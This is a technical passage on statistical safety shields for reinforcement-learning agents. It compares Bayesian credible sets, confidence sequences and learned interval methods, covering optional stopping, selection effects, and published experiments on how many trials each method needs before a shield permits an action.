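The problem in the satellite case can also arise for a shield on a ground robot. Suppose a robot has to avoid a post, their combined radius is 0.5 metres, and the estimate of the post's position has a standard deviation of 2 metres in each direction. With a flat prior, the posterior probability of a collision is at most 3.1 percent, even if the robot drives straight at the estimated position. A shield that uses the posterior mean risk with θ at 5 percent therefore never intervenes. The exceedance rule never intervenes either if δ is also 5 percent. For any given position of the post, the robot either hits it or doesn't, so the posterior probability that the risk exceeds θ equals the posterior probability of a collision.

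A Bayesian shield can avoid this kind of false confidence by guarding against every position in a credible set instead of averaging over the positions. Such a shield does intervene, because the set includes positions in the robot's path. The Gaussian-process shield of Goodall and Belardinelli applies a similar test to the robot's own predicted position.

Whether the posterior overestimates or underestimates the danger depends on how much prior probability is on harmful possibilities. For the route over ten ramps, independent uniform priors put almost all the probability on dangerous routes, so the posterior overestimates the danger. For the post, the flat prior puts almost all the probability on harmless positions. That would be reasonable if the robot crossed a large field at random. But if its charging station is next to the post, the robot heads towards the post on every trip, and collisions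 will be far more common than the flat prior implies.

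## Whether repeated updating weakens a Bayesian shield

A frequentist who wants to recheck the wet ramp after every crossing needs a confidence sequence, which raises the number of clean trials required from 59 to 158. Many Bayesians consider the extra trials unnecessary. Suppose one engineer planned 58 trials, and another checked after every trial and stopped at 58 because the record looked good. They have the same data, so with the same prior they get the same posterior. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* argues that the decision to stop collecting data should not affect how a rational person updates beliefs.

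### Why the stopping rule cancels

Let $g(a_t \mid h_t)$ be the probability that the agent, restricted by its shield, takes action $a_t$ after the recorded history $h_t$. In an environment with transition probabilities *P*, a whole run has probability

$$\prod_t g(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The decision to stop adds one more factor that depends only on the history. All these factors are the same for every value of *P*, so they cancel in Bayes' rule and only the transition counts matter. The formula for the posterior therefore stays the same whatever the agent chooses to try and whatever the shield blocks.

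Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, state two conditions for this cancellation. First, each outcome may depend on the history only through the current action, which holds in any MDP. Second, each choice may depend on the environment only through the recorded history. The second condition fails if a supervisor sees a puddle and calls off a crossing without logging it, because the puddle was evidence of danger that the counts don't include.

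Discarding data can do even more damage. Suppose the robot repeats batches of 58 trials on one ramp until it gets a clean batch, and the shield receives only that batch. Any ramp that doesn't slip every time will eventually produce a clean batch, so the batch carries no information about the slip rate. The correct posterior is the uniform prior, which gives a 95 percent probability that the slip rate exceeds 5 percent, but the shield computes 4.8 percent. If the robot instead moves to a new ramp after every failed batch, 4.8 percent is correct. García Rasines's *Notes. Week 5* attributes this distinction between fixed and redrawn parameters to Yekutieli.

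The stopping threshold can also carry information. If an engineer demands longer clean records on ramps that look slippery, the length demanded is evidence about the ramp. Kristensen and Parner analyse a clinical trial with one interim check and show that the Bayesian estimate includes a correction much like the frequentist one when the prior links the threshold to the treatment effect.

### Calibration at any stopping time

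Suppose nature draws the environment from the prior, and the shield permits an action as soon as the posterior probability that its risk exceeds θ is at most δ. Let *d* stand for any record at which the shield permits the action for the first time. Each run contains at most one such record, so

$$\Pr(\text{risk} > \theta,\ \text{permitted}) = \sum_d \Pr(d)\,\Pr(\text{risk} > \theta \mid d) \;\le\; \delta \sum_d \Pr(d) = \delta\,\Pr(\text{permitted}).$$

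Dividing by the probability that the shield permits an action shows that at most a fraction δ of permitted actions are too risky, however often the shield checks. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) proves this kind of calibration for much more general models and stopping rules.

With θ and δ at 5 percent and a uniform prior, the ramp passes with no slips in 58 trials, one slip in 92, or two slips in 123. The table shows the results for 100,000 ramps drawn from that prior, with the shield checking after 58, 92 and 123 trials.

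| Record at first permission | Posterior probability that the slip rate exceeds 5% | Ramps permitted, of 100,000 | Of these, above 5% | Chance that a ramp just above 5% has been permitted by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 slips in 58 | 4.85% | 1,695 | 82 | 5.1% |
| 1 slip in 92 | 5.00% | 678 | 34 | 7.8% |
| 2 slips in 123 | 4.95% | 390 | 19 | 9.7% |

The last column gives the frequentist error rate for a single ramp at the limit. This rate grows with every look, as it did with the repeated Clopper-Pearson tests.

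Extra looks also let through more safe ramps, so the posterior probabilities don't rise. Over the three looks, the number of dangerous ramps permitted grows from 82 to 135, and the number of safe ones from about 1,610 to 2,630. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* gives the same intuition for scientific experiments, where a stopping rule makes convenient data more likely under both hypotheses.

Of the 95,000 dangerous ramps in this population, those with a slip rate above 5 percent, the shield permits only 0.14 percent, because most have slip rates too high to come close to passing. The 9.7 percent figure applies to the few with slip rates just above 5 percent.

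### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

Since the 1950s, critics of the Bayesian position have pointed out that an experimenter could keep collecting data until the posterior supports the desired answer. This works on a ramp with a slip rate of exactly 5 percent, because endless checks are certain to produce a record that passes, just as they are with repeated fixed-sample tests. If the rate is slightly higher, the experimenter is still very likely to succeed, though it may take an enormous number of trials.

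A Bayesian can reply that such ramps are rare under the prior. A uniform prior gives slip rates between 5.0 and 5.1 percent a probability of only 0.1 percent, so an engineer who believes that prior has little reason to expect to be fooled. The average error is also limited. Under the prior, the odds that the ramp is acceptable are 1 to 19, and the shield needs odds of 19 to 1. The **Bayes factor**, the number by which the data multiply the odds, must therefore reach 361. Ville's inequality limits the probability of this to 1/361, or 0.28 percent, for a dangerous ramp drawn from the prior, however often the engineer checks the data.

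Hendriksen and colleagues call this kind of guarantee semi-frequentist, because it limits false positives only on average over the prior. The guarantee becomes fully frequentist when the dangerous hypothesis is a single value. If every dangerous ramp slipped exactly 6 percent of the time and every safe one 1 percent, a Bayes factor threshold of 361 would limit the chance of error on each dangerous ramp to 0.28 percent, even if the engineer had misjudged how common such ramps are.

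The error rate from stopping on a Bayes factor still depends on the threshold. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) calls this kind of stopping valid but reports simulations by Kruschke in which it wrongly rejected the null hypothesis for a fair coin in just over 20 percent of cases. With repeated significance tests, the rate of false rejections tended towards 100 percent. When the null hypothesis is a single value, a Bayes factor threshold of *B* limits the error rate to 1/*B*, so Kruschke's threshold must have been about 5 or lower.

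With a wrong prior, extra looks lead the shield to permit more dangerous actions. In the earlier environment with 360 dangerous actions and 40 safe ones, going from one look to three raises the number of dangerous actions permitted from about 10 to 17 and the number of safe ones from 22 to 36. The dangerous share of permitted actions hardly changes, but an agent that searches for reward has about seven more dangerous actions to find.

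The shield can correct a mistaken permission because it keeps updating. If it permits a ramp after 58 clean trials, a slip on any of the next 33 crossings raises the posterior probability of danger back above 5 percent, and the shield blocks the ramp again. With a slip rate of 5 percent, the chance of at least one slip in those 33 crossings is 82 percent, but the correction comes only after an accident.

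### Default priors

The calibration proof assumes that environments come from the prior. De Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, examine what happens when researchers choose a prior for convenience. They first reproduce the simulation evidence for the Bayesian side. The true mean is zero in half of the simulated experiments and drawn from a standard normal prior in the other half. Sampling stops when the odds reach 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. Among experiments that end with given odds, the two hypotheses are true in that proportion, just as they are with a fixed sample size.

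De Heide and Grünwald then keep the true value fixed. In their example, wheat grows to an average of 1 metre with an old fertilizer and 1.3 metres with a new one, while the analysis uses a standard default prior for the size of the effect. The stated odds are slightly off with ten observations, but with optional stopping they are clearly too high in the experiments that stop early. Other plausible effect sizes give similar results, and they conclude that optional stopping makes the answer more sensitive to the prior.

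For some quantities, such as the unknown noise level in a comparison of means, a suitable prior keeps the odds calibrated at every true value. But de Heide and Grünwald know of no such prior for the probability of a yes-or-no event, so a shield that estimates slip rates cannot rely on one.

Some default priors depend on the stopping rule, which undermines the original argument. The Jeffreys prior has both beta parameters equal to one half only if the number of trials is fixed. If the engineer plans to stop at the first slip, the Jeffreys method instead gives a density proportional to $1/(q\sqrt{1-q})$. Suppose the first slip comes on trial 59 and testing ends there. The posterior probability that the slip rate exceeds 5 percent is about 11 percent under the fixed-sample prior and just under 5 percent under the first-slip prior. A shield that updates at will therefore needs a prior that is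 settled before the first trial and doesn't depend on when testing ends.

De Heide and Grünwald describe testing whether people believe their priors by asking if they would bet on them. An engineer with a uniform prior should accept a bet at 19 to 1 that an untested ramp slips more than 5 percent of the time. Anyone who would refuse is using the prior as a tool, not as a belief, and the calibration proof then gives little assurance about real ramps. Hendriksen and colleagues expect most researchers to want error limits that hold whatever the truth is when the stakes are high, and a shield makes high-stakes decisions all the time.

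One compromise is to keep the Bayesian rule but choose its threshold by frequentist standards. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, in draft guidance, asks sponsors to evaluate before a trial begins how a Bayesian design would perform, often by simulation. On the ramp, the engineer could require a posterior probability of danger of at most 2.4 percent instead of 5. The three looks then come after 72, 110 and 142 trials, and the chance of permitting a ramp just above the limit falls from 9.7 to 4.8 percent. This threshold works only for the planned looks, and each additional look requires a stricter one.

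### Picking the action that looks safest

A shield also compares actions, and the minimum in its recursion favours the one with the luckiest record. A fixed-sample interval does not account for this selection. If a robot tries each of ten ramps 59 times, and every ramp has a true slip rate of 6 percent, a ramp chosen in advance has a 2.6 percent chance of a clean record, which would put its 95 percent Clopper-Pearson limit below the true rate. For the ramp with the fewest slips, the chance is 23 percent, because any of the ten could have the clean record.

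Dividing δ among the ten ramps accounts for the shield's choice of ramp. With 59 clean trials, the upper limit for each ramp is 8.6 percent, and the true rate is within that limit. All ten limits hold together with probability at least 95 percent, so the limit for whichever ramp the shield selects holds with at least that probability. Confidence sequences also keep the limits valid when the decision to stop testing depends on the results.

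The Bayesian answer depends on how the prior links the ramps. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) considers a laboratory that tests ten drug compounds and picks the one with the highest measured activity. If the prior treats the compounds as independent, the posterior for the winner is the same as if the laboratory had tested it alone. Senn simulated this by drawing the true activities from the prior. For any given measurement, the average true activity was the same for winners as for compounds chosen at random. Winners had higher measurements, but Bayesian shrinkage towards the prior mean already accounted for their luck.

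Senn explains that an independent prior amounts to knowing the whole population of compounds in advance. The other nine are a few more draws from that known population, so their results add nothing. The same applies to a shield with a separate uniform prior for each ramp. In the example with ten equally dangerous ramps, its 95 percent credible limit for the selected ramp is too low 23 percent of the time, as often as the fixed-sample limit.

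A hierarchical prior makes the other ramps' results relevant. Suppose the engineer thinks the floor is equally likely to be dry, in which case all ten ramps slip 1 percent of the time, or wet, in which case they all slip 6 percent of the time. Given only the 59 clean trials of the selected ramp, the probability of a wet floor is 4.5 percent, and the shield would permit the crossing. If the other nine ramps had 32 slips in 531 trials, the floor is almost certainly wet, and the shield would block the crossing.

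The correction depends on how similar the engineer assumes the actions to be. In one of Senn's examples, the winner has a measured activity of 3, the other compounds average 1, and the prior mean is 0. With independent priors, the estimate for the winner is 2. With 100 compounds assumed to be identical, it is about 1. If they are assumed to be only loosely related, it can exceed 2, because the others' good results raise expectations for the whole class. Senn finds this dependence on the prior disturbing. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, also questions the conventional view that a Bayesian never needs to adjust for selection, and considers a posterior that accounts for the selection.

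## How much data and freedom each approach costs

A shield blocks an action until the data show that it is safe enough, so a method that needs more data restricts the agent's choices for longer. The most direct comparisons are between Hoeffding intervals and a Bayesian method called linearly updating intervals. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) uses the Bayesian method to learn MDPs, and Brorholt and colleagues made it the default in their adaptive shield.

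### Linearly updating intervals

The engineer starts with an interval from *L* to *U* for each transition probability and with two prior strengths, such as 5 and 10. A prior strength is a number of imaginary trials behind the starting interval. If *k* of *N* real trials led to the next state in question, the new limits are

$$L' = \frac{nL + k}{n+N}, \qquad U' = \frac{nU+k}{n+N}.$$

The value of *n* depends on whether the data agree with the prior. All the lower limits use the smaller strength if any next state occurred less often than its lower limit allows, and the larger strength otherwise. Likewise, all the upper limits use the smaller strength if any next state occurred more often than its upper limit allows. Data that contradict the prior therefore outweigh it sooner. After each update, the method adds *N* to both strengths.

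Suppose the engineer expects a slip rate between 1 and 5 percent, with strengths 5 and 10. If the robot slips 3 times in 100 crossings, the new interval runs from 2.8 to 3.2 percent. If it slips 20 times, the interval runs from 19.1 to 19.3 percent. The method has almost completely abandoned the prior, but the interval's width does not show that the prior was wrong. Suilen and colleagues write that an interval can grow again after such a conflict. Under their printed rule, this can happen with three or more next states. With only two, as here, more slips than expected also means fewer clean crossings than expected, so both limits use the smaller strength and the interval always shrinks. Testing each outcome separately would have given 18.3 to 19.3 percent.

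Suilen and colleagues call the method Bayesian because each limit comes from a conjugate prior. *U′* is the posterior mean when the prior is treated as *n* imaginary trials, of which a share *U* ended in a slip. *L′* is the posterior mean when that share is *L*. The interval is therefore a range of posterior means, one for each prior in a set. It leaves out the spread of each posterior around its mean, so it is not a credible set.

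This omission becomes more serious as data accumulate, because the interval's width shrinks as 1/*N* while the chance error in the observed frequency shrinks only as 1/√*N*. The table compares the two kinds of interval for an environment with 400 risky actions, each with two outcomes. The linearly updating intervals start at 0.01 to 99.99 percent with strengths 5 and 10, as in the 2022 experiments, and the Hoeffding intervals split δ = 0.1 across all 800 transitions.

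| Trials of one action | Half-width, linearly updating | Half-width, Hoeffding | Standard error of the observed frequency at a 5% slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 points | 22 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.5 points | 7.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.05 points | 2.2 points | 0.2 points |

With 100 trials, the linearly updating interval extends about two standard errors on each side, much like an ordinary 95 percent interval. With 10,000 trials, it misses the true value most of the time. If a ramp slips just over 5 percent of the time and θ is 5 percent, a shield using this interval would wrongly permit the crossing 8 percent of the time after 1,000 trials and 33 percent after 10,000, approaching one half as trials increase. On a ramp that is clearly too slippery, the error disappears with enough data because the interval converges to the true slip rate. This convergence is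 the method's only guarantee, and it doesn't bound the error at any particular sample size.

### The experiments of 2022

Suilen and colleagues tested learned intervals without a shield. Their agent explored optimistically, and after each update they computed a robust policy from the intervals and measured its performance in the true MDP. They compared linearly updating intervals with Hoeffding intervals, smoothed point estimates, and intervals from UCRL2, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps confidence sets. The tasks were a chain of 30 states in which a failure sends the agent back to the start, an aircraft that must avoid another, a slippery grid with traps, a choice among 99 options with different success rates, and two versions of a betting game. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

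Linearly updating intervals reached the best policy first in every task, although Hoeffding intervals were about as fast in the chain and the grid. UCRL2 was the slowest. In the chain, all three interval methods chose the wrong actions for a while, probably because of unlucky estimates. The two faster methods recovered within about 100 runs through the environment, but UCRL2 recovered only after 100,000.

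UCRL2's result says little about frequentist methods in general. Its margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\,\ln(2At/\gamma)}{N}},$$

where *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *t* the time step and γ the error probability. UCRL2 uses this margin for the L1 distance between whole distributions, but the experiment applied it to every single probability. With 30 states, and leaving the logarithms aside, it is about 29 times as wide as Hoeffding's margin, so it takes about 840 times as much data to become equally narrow.

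The Hoeffding intervals may also be wrong. According to the paper, Suilen and colleagues divided the margin by the number of transitions, whereas a union bound divides the error probability. The grid has 1,450 transitions, so dividing the margin would make the intervals far too narrow to justify the stated guarantee. The paper's description may be a misprint, but if the software follows it, the experiment understates how much data valid Hoeffding intervals need.

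Point estimates often predicted better performance than the policy achieved, while the interval methods mostly erred on the cautious side. In the betting game with a win probability of 20 percent, only the point estimates led to bad policies, and they needed almost 10,000 games to recover. This game was an easy test for the robust methods, however, because the best policy is to hardly bet at all, and an agent that assumes the worst does that without any data.

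In the last test, the team changed the transition probabilities partway through learning. They capped the prior strengths so that old data gradually lost influence, and they left out Hoeffding intervals, whose guarantee assumes a fixed distribution. Only linearly updating intervals led to the best policy both before and after the change, and a lower cap made them adapt faster. But the cap makes the intervals even less reliable as measures of uncertainty. With a cap of 100 and updates every 100 trials, each update halves the width of an interval for a two-outcome action. After eleven updates, the interval for a ramp that slips 5 percent of the time is about 0.01 percentage points wide, but its centre still varies by about 1.3 percentage points from one dataset to another.

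### Adaptive shields in 2026

Brorholt and colleagues tested these estimators inside a shield that changes while the agent learns. They compared the smoothed point estimate with linearly updating and Hoeffding intervals, and built both a robust and an optimistic shield from each kind of interval. The baselines were an agent with no shield and one whose shield used the true probabilities. The environments were the predator, two-road and gravity-well environments, an aircraft task with 1,665 states, and a grid with several goals and holes. They ran each of 21 configurations 100 times. After each run, they estimated the policy's reward from 1,000 episodes and used the true model to calculate its exact probability of an unsafe episode.

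During training, the default learned shield allowed about as many violations as the shield with the true probabilities in most environments, and generally fewer than with no shield. In the gravity environment, the unshielded agent ended with a reward of 30.35 and crashed in 99.2 percent of episodes. The shield with the true probabilities reduced the reward to 19.86 and crashes to 4.5 percent. With the default learned shield, the reward was 8.27 and the agent crashed in 3.9 percent of episodes. Using learned rather than true probabilities therefore reduced the reward by more than half at a similar level of risk.

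The loss in performance depended heavily on how often the shield changed. The next table covers the robust shield with linearly updating intervals. Each cell shows the final policy's average reward and its probability of an unsafe episode.

| Environment | New shield every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 (default) | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.72, 7.0% |
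| Predator | −10.74, 9.7% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Holes | 78.71, 5.4% | 57.05, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Two roads | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% |
| Gravity well | −2.32, 0.0% | 8.27, 3.9% | 12.92, 8.2% |

No update schedule was best in every task. In the gravity well task, frequent updates led to a policy that avoided all danger but earned no reward. In the aircraft and predator tasks, frequent updates made the final policy less safe, even though the shield used the newest data.

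### Why a more cautious shield can be less safe

In the aircraft task, robust shields surprisingly did not always lead to safer policies than optimistic ones. Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the agent gathers data. The agent first finds an imperfect route and follows it often, so the intervals along that route become narrow. Other routes keep wide intervals and look dangerous in the worst case, so the shield keeps the agent on the route it knows.

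For example, suppose action A has failed 16 times in 200 trials, so its upper limit is 12.4 percent. Action B is much safer and has not failed, but the agent has tried it only five times, so its upper limit is 50 percent. With θ at 5 percent, neither action passes, and the shield's fallback margin of one percentage point leaves only A. B needs 33 trials without a failure before this shield permits it too, whereas an optimistic shield would permit it from the start. If the state has three actions and the agent explores at random on 5 percent of its steps, it tries B on about one visit in 60, so the remaining 28 trials take about 1,700 visits.

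The results for different update schedules fit this explanation. In the aircraft task, longer waits between updates led to safer final policies, presumably because the agent had tried more routes before the shield started to favour one. The shield used the fallback rule most of the time in this task. The other aircraft moves at random, and learning its behaviour takes more data than learning the position of a fixed obstacle. θ imposes no limit while the shield is in fallback mode, which helps explain why 8.3 percent of episodes were unsafe under a shield with θ = 5 percent.

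In the other environments, most shields could apply θ in most states after one or two updates. The exception was the Hoeffding shield, which sometimes never had enough data and kept falling back on the least risky actions. The ramp shows how much data needs differ. The next table uses the same 400 two-outcome actions as before, with θ at 5 percent, δ at 10 percent and the study's prior settings. It adds two frequentist methods that the study did not test.

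| Method | Clean trials before the shield permits an action | Statistical guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly updating intervals | 95 | None at a finite sample size |
| Point estimate with prior weight 10 | 162 | None at a finite sample size |
| Clopper-Pearson, upper limit only | 162 | One look, all 400 actions |
| Uniform mixture (confidence sequence) | 271 | Unlimited looks, all 400 actions |
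| Hoeffding interval around the smoothed estimate | about 2,280 | Intended for one look, all 400 actions |

In this example, the Hoeffding interval needs 24 times as much data as linearly updating intervals, but most of that gap has nothing to do with Bayesian statistics. The study compares linearly updating intervals, which have no finite-sample guarantee, with the Hoeffding interval, which is one of the least data-efficient ways to get one. A confidence sequence, which accounts for every update during the run, needs less than three times as many trials as linearly updating intervals. Similarly, in statistical model checking, better intervals and schedules reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 50 without any prior.

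The table also shows why the point estimate could be more restrictive than a "robust" interval. For a two-outcome action, the point estimate's prior weight of 10 has the same effect as nine imaginary accidents, while the linearly updating interval starts with only about five after a clean record. The engineer's choice of settings, not the use of intervals, therefore determines which of the two is more cautious.

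### Behaviour, but not guarantees

Brorholt and colleagues compared practical performance, and their design does not allow conclusions about whether any guarantee holds. One reason is that the agent explores without the shield on 5 percent of its steps. In an episode of 100 steps, the chance of at least one such step is 99.4 percent. The violations during training therefore come from both the shield and the unshielded steps. When the team restricted exploration to permitted actions, the agent did about as well in some environments, but in the predator and gravity environments it stopped finding better routes, so part of the freedom in these results came from actions no shield had approved.

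The Hoeffding intervals also don't support a guarantee for the whole run, because the formula divides δ among the transitions but not among the updates. A run of 10,000 episodes builds ten shields, nine of them from data, and each of the nine uses the full δ of 10 percent. Dividing δ by nine would widen the intervals by only 11 percent in the 400-action example, but strictly, a shield that updates during training needs a confidence sequence. The intervals are also centred on the smoothed estimate, which causes the same problem as in the offline shield of Galesloot and colleagues.

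Finally, the study kept the priors fixed and left varying them to future research. Suilen and colleagues had found little difference between several prior strengths, but they varied only the strength, used a single grid task, and judged the results by the policy's performance. If accidents are rare, a prior that wrongly favours low risk could double their number and leave performance almost unchanged. Linearly updating intervals also start from a range of nearly 0 to 100 percent in those experiments, so the results don't show how much a shield could gain from real prior knowledge, the main attraction of a Bayesian method.

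### Choosing with one method and certifying with another

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, avoid choosing between efficient intervals and valid ones. They consider a policy that must work in many related environments, such as a policy for flying a drone in wind conditions that differ each day. The distribution of wind conditions is unknown, and so are the transition probabilities on any given day.

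They sample 600 environments in most tasks and use half of them to find a policy. Any method will do here, because the policy needs no guarantee yet. They then build valid confidence intervals for each of the other 300 environments and compute the policy's worst-case performance in each. The lowest value is the certified performance, and a theorem limits the probability that the policy will perform below it in a new environment. Hashimoto and colleagues separate exploration data from certification data in the same way for their shield.

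In the drone task, the policy had at least a 0.711 probability of reaching its goal without a collision in every sampled environment, and the certified value was 0.710. With 99 percent confidence, the probability falls below the certified value in at most 2.7 percent of new environments. This limit would have been 1.5 percent if the 300 environments had been known exactly, so learning them from data did not raise it by much. When the policy was tested in 1,000 fresh environments, it fell below the certified value in 0.3 percent of them. The method required up to a million simulation runs in each of the 600 environments.

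For the first stage, Schnitzer and colleagues compare policies from linearly updating intervals, point estimates, UCRL2 and valid confidence intervals. They say linearly updating intervals are tighter in practice but aren't guaranteed to include the true model. However, their experiment can't support a conclusion about this method because they set its prior strength to zero. With *n* = 0, both limits in the update rule equal *k*/*N*, so after the first update the interval shrinks to the observed frequency, which is a point estimate.

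Another of their comparisons shows a drawback of worst-case planning that more data cannot remove. In a short chain, one action moves the agent forward with probability *p* and otherwise sends it back to the start, and the other does the same with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* varies between environments. In the worst sampled environment, the best policy from merged intervals needed 485 steps on average, while a policy from reinforcement learning needed 127. An agent that picks between the two actions at random moves forward half the time whatever *p* is, and needs 126. Interval methods normally produce policies without random choices, and they assume the worst for every transition at once. The interval policy was still better than the learned one in the other five tasks, clearly in four and slightly in the aircraft task.

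### The missing comparison

None of these three studies measured how often the learned intervals contained the true probabilities, although all of them used simulators in which those probabilities were known. None of them included a credible set or a confidence sequence either. The gains from credible sets come from tasks with fixed datasets, and those from confidence sequences come from model checking, where no actions are blocked. An engineer comparing a posterior shield with a time-uniform one therefore has to combine results from tasks with different goals.

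An experiment to settle this would compare three shields in the same environments. The first would use posterior quantiles, the second would use fixed-sample intervals with the full δ at every update, and the third would use a confidence sequence. At each update, experimenters would record whether the limits hold for all actions, how many dangerous actions each shield permits and how many safe ones it blocks. They would also vary the prior, including priors that underestimate the danger, and ban exploration outside the shield so that every violation could be attributed to the shield.

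Each shield changes the data it receives, which makes a fair comparison harder. One solution is to let one shield control the agent while the other two compute their limits from the same record. Any differences between the limits then come from the statistical methods, because all three shields use the same trials. Separate runs in which each shield controls the agent would then measure violations and reward, including the effect of the agent getting stuck on a familiar route.

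Checking the limits would take more runs than the existing studies used. If the limits fail in 5 of 100 runs, the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate is 1.6 to 11.3 percent, which is too wide to distinguish a valid method from one that fails twice as often as its guarantee allows. With 50 failures in 1,000 runs, the interval narrows to 3.7 to 6.5 percent. Checking a δ of 0.1 percent would take 2,995 runs with no failures.

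## Assumptions that both kinds of guarantee need

Both kinds of guarantee require that the shield's designer knows every possible outcome and has chosen the right states, and that the probabilities stay fixed. A programmer can ensure these conditions in a simulator, but outside one the designer has to assume them. When one of these assumptions is false, credible sets and confidence sets usually both fail, and more data only narrows them around the wrong quantity.

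### Outcomes that have never occurred

Suppose the wet ramp can also collapse. No matter how many crossings go well, the probability of a collapse may be positive but too small for the data to reveal. A shield can still bound the risk over a limited number of crossings. After 299 crossings without a collapse, the 95 percent upper limit on its probability per crossing is 1 percent, so at that confidence level ten more crossings carry at most a 9.6 percent risk of one. But if the probability is fixed and positive, a collapse is certain to happen eventually in an unlimited run.

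*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a system seems to be stuck moving between two states. If one of them has an unobserved exit, the system will eventually take it, however improbable it is. In the example, such an exit would raise the probability of reaching a certain state from 50 to 100 percent. If that state were a bad one, a shield whose model lacked the exit would underestimate the risk by half.

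The usual remedies are for the designer to supply either the transition graph, which lists the possible next states of every action, as Brorholt and colleagues assume, or a minimum probability $p_{\min}$, with the assumption that every transition is either impossible or at least that likely. If an action has an outcome outside a given list, the probability that *n* trials all miss it is at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. This is the same calculation as for a clean record on the ramp, with $p_{\min}$ in place of θ. At δ = 0.05, it takes 299 trials to rule out an unlisted outcome when $p_{\min}$ is 0.01. If 400 actions share δ equally, each needs 895 trials. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) uses this test to decide whether a system can still leave a group of states.

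The figure of 299 holds only if the list existed before the trials. If the shield compiles the list from the same trials, as many as 100 outcomes could each have a probability of 1 percent, and any of them might be missing. A union bound then requires 757 trials. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe another test, which adds up the lower confidence limits of all the outcomes seen so far. If the sum exceeds $1-p_{\min}$, too little probability remains for another outcome. (They print $p_{\min}$ instead of $1-p_{\min}$, apparently by mistake.) For an action that always has the same outcome, this test also needs 299 trials. For one with two equally likely outcomes, it needs nearly 39,000, because both lower limits have to come very close to the observed frequencies.

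Not knowing the graph can make a guarantee much less precise. Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm on 16 verification tasks for 30 minutes each. Given the number of possible next states for each action, it narrowed the answer to an interval less than 0.1 wide in all 16 tasks. Given only a minimum transition probability, it did so in six, and in five it did not narrow the interval at all.

A Dirichlet prior contains the same assumption, but it is easier to overlook. The prior gives probability zero to every outcome not on its list, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. If the list contains only "crossed" and "slipped", then even before the first trial the model rules out a collapse. Listing every state avoids this but makes the shield very cautious. Suppose an action in the 225-state gridworld has led to the same cell in all of 100 trials. With a uniform Dirichlet prior over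 all the cells, the other 224 still have a combined probability of 69 percent.

A better solution is to add an outcome called "anything else" and treat it as a violation. With a uniform prior over the three outcomes, after 297 clean crossings the posterior probability that "anything else" has more than a 1 percent chance of occurring falls to 5 percent. The frequentist test needs almost the same number of trials, but adding the outcome makes the assumption explicit.

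Frequentists usually state the assumption more explicitly, because their theorems include the graph or $p_{\min}$ as a condition. Neither school can confirm it from data, since an outcome rarer than $p_{\min}$ would probably be missing from the data, just as an impossible one would be. But observing a single outcome that the graph doesn't list proves the graph wrong, so a shield should check for such outcomes at every step.

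### States that hide a difference

A shield often uses a simplified state, which reduces the data it needs but can merge situations with different risks. Suppose the state "on the ramp" covers both a dry side, where the robot slips on 1 percent of crossings, and a wet side, where it slips on 10 percent. During training the robot takes the dry side nine times out of ten, so it slips on 1.9 percent of crossings overall. After 19 slips in 1,000 crossings, the Clopper-Pearson limit and the credible limit from a uniform prior are both about 2.8 percent. If a new reward leads the robot to take the wet side, it will slip on 10 percent of crossings, which is above both limits.

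Both limits were reasonable for the mix of crossings that the training policy produced. But the merged state has no single slip probability for either set to contain, because the slip frequency depends on the policy. A robust shield would need an ambiguity set that covers both sides of the ramp, and it cannot learn that set from records that don't distinguish the two sides.

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) built shields from models in which both the simplified states and the probabilities are learned. In their gridworlds, the agent knows its exact position, but the shield receives only the terrain and the directions of any neighbouring pits. A learning algorithm arranges the recorded runs in a tree and merges two points if what followed them does not differ significantly. The observed frequencies in the merged tree become the transition probabilities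 of an MDP, which the shield uses to look two steps ahead.

With few data, this procedure can easily merge situations that differ. Suppose the robot slips 1 percent of the time on one side of the ramp and 10 percent on the other. If it crosses each side 20 times, a standard test at the 5 percent level (Fisher's exact test) would detect the difference only about 4 percent of the time. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that a model learned from finite data has no guarantee.

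The experiments covered 24 slippery gridworlds, with three layouts in eight sizes. Each agent trained for 30,000 episodes and got a new shield every 1,000, and each experiment was repeated 30 times. In a zigzag layout with pits beside the direct route, the shield made almost no difference in the three smallest grids. In the fourth-smallest, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the largest grid with walls, shielded agents reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still had not after 30,000. The number of violations fell as the agents improved. In the third layout, which had slippery shortcuts, the shield made little difference at any size.

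Some results suggest problems with the simplified states. In the three smallest grids with walls, the learned model had more states than the grid had tiles. Different tiles can look the same to the shield, so the algorithm has to add states to track how the agent got there. In the largest zigzag grid, the number of violations still varied widely between runs at the end of training, and Tappler and colleagues suspect that some models had missed information relevant to safety.

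Later work has not solved this problem. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2023) extends automata learning to continuous states, which it groups by clustering, but leaves shielding to future research. Brorholt and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the states are known.

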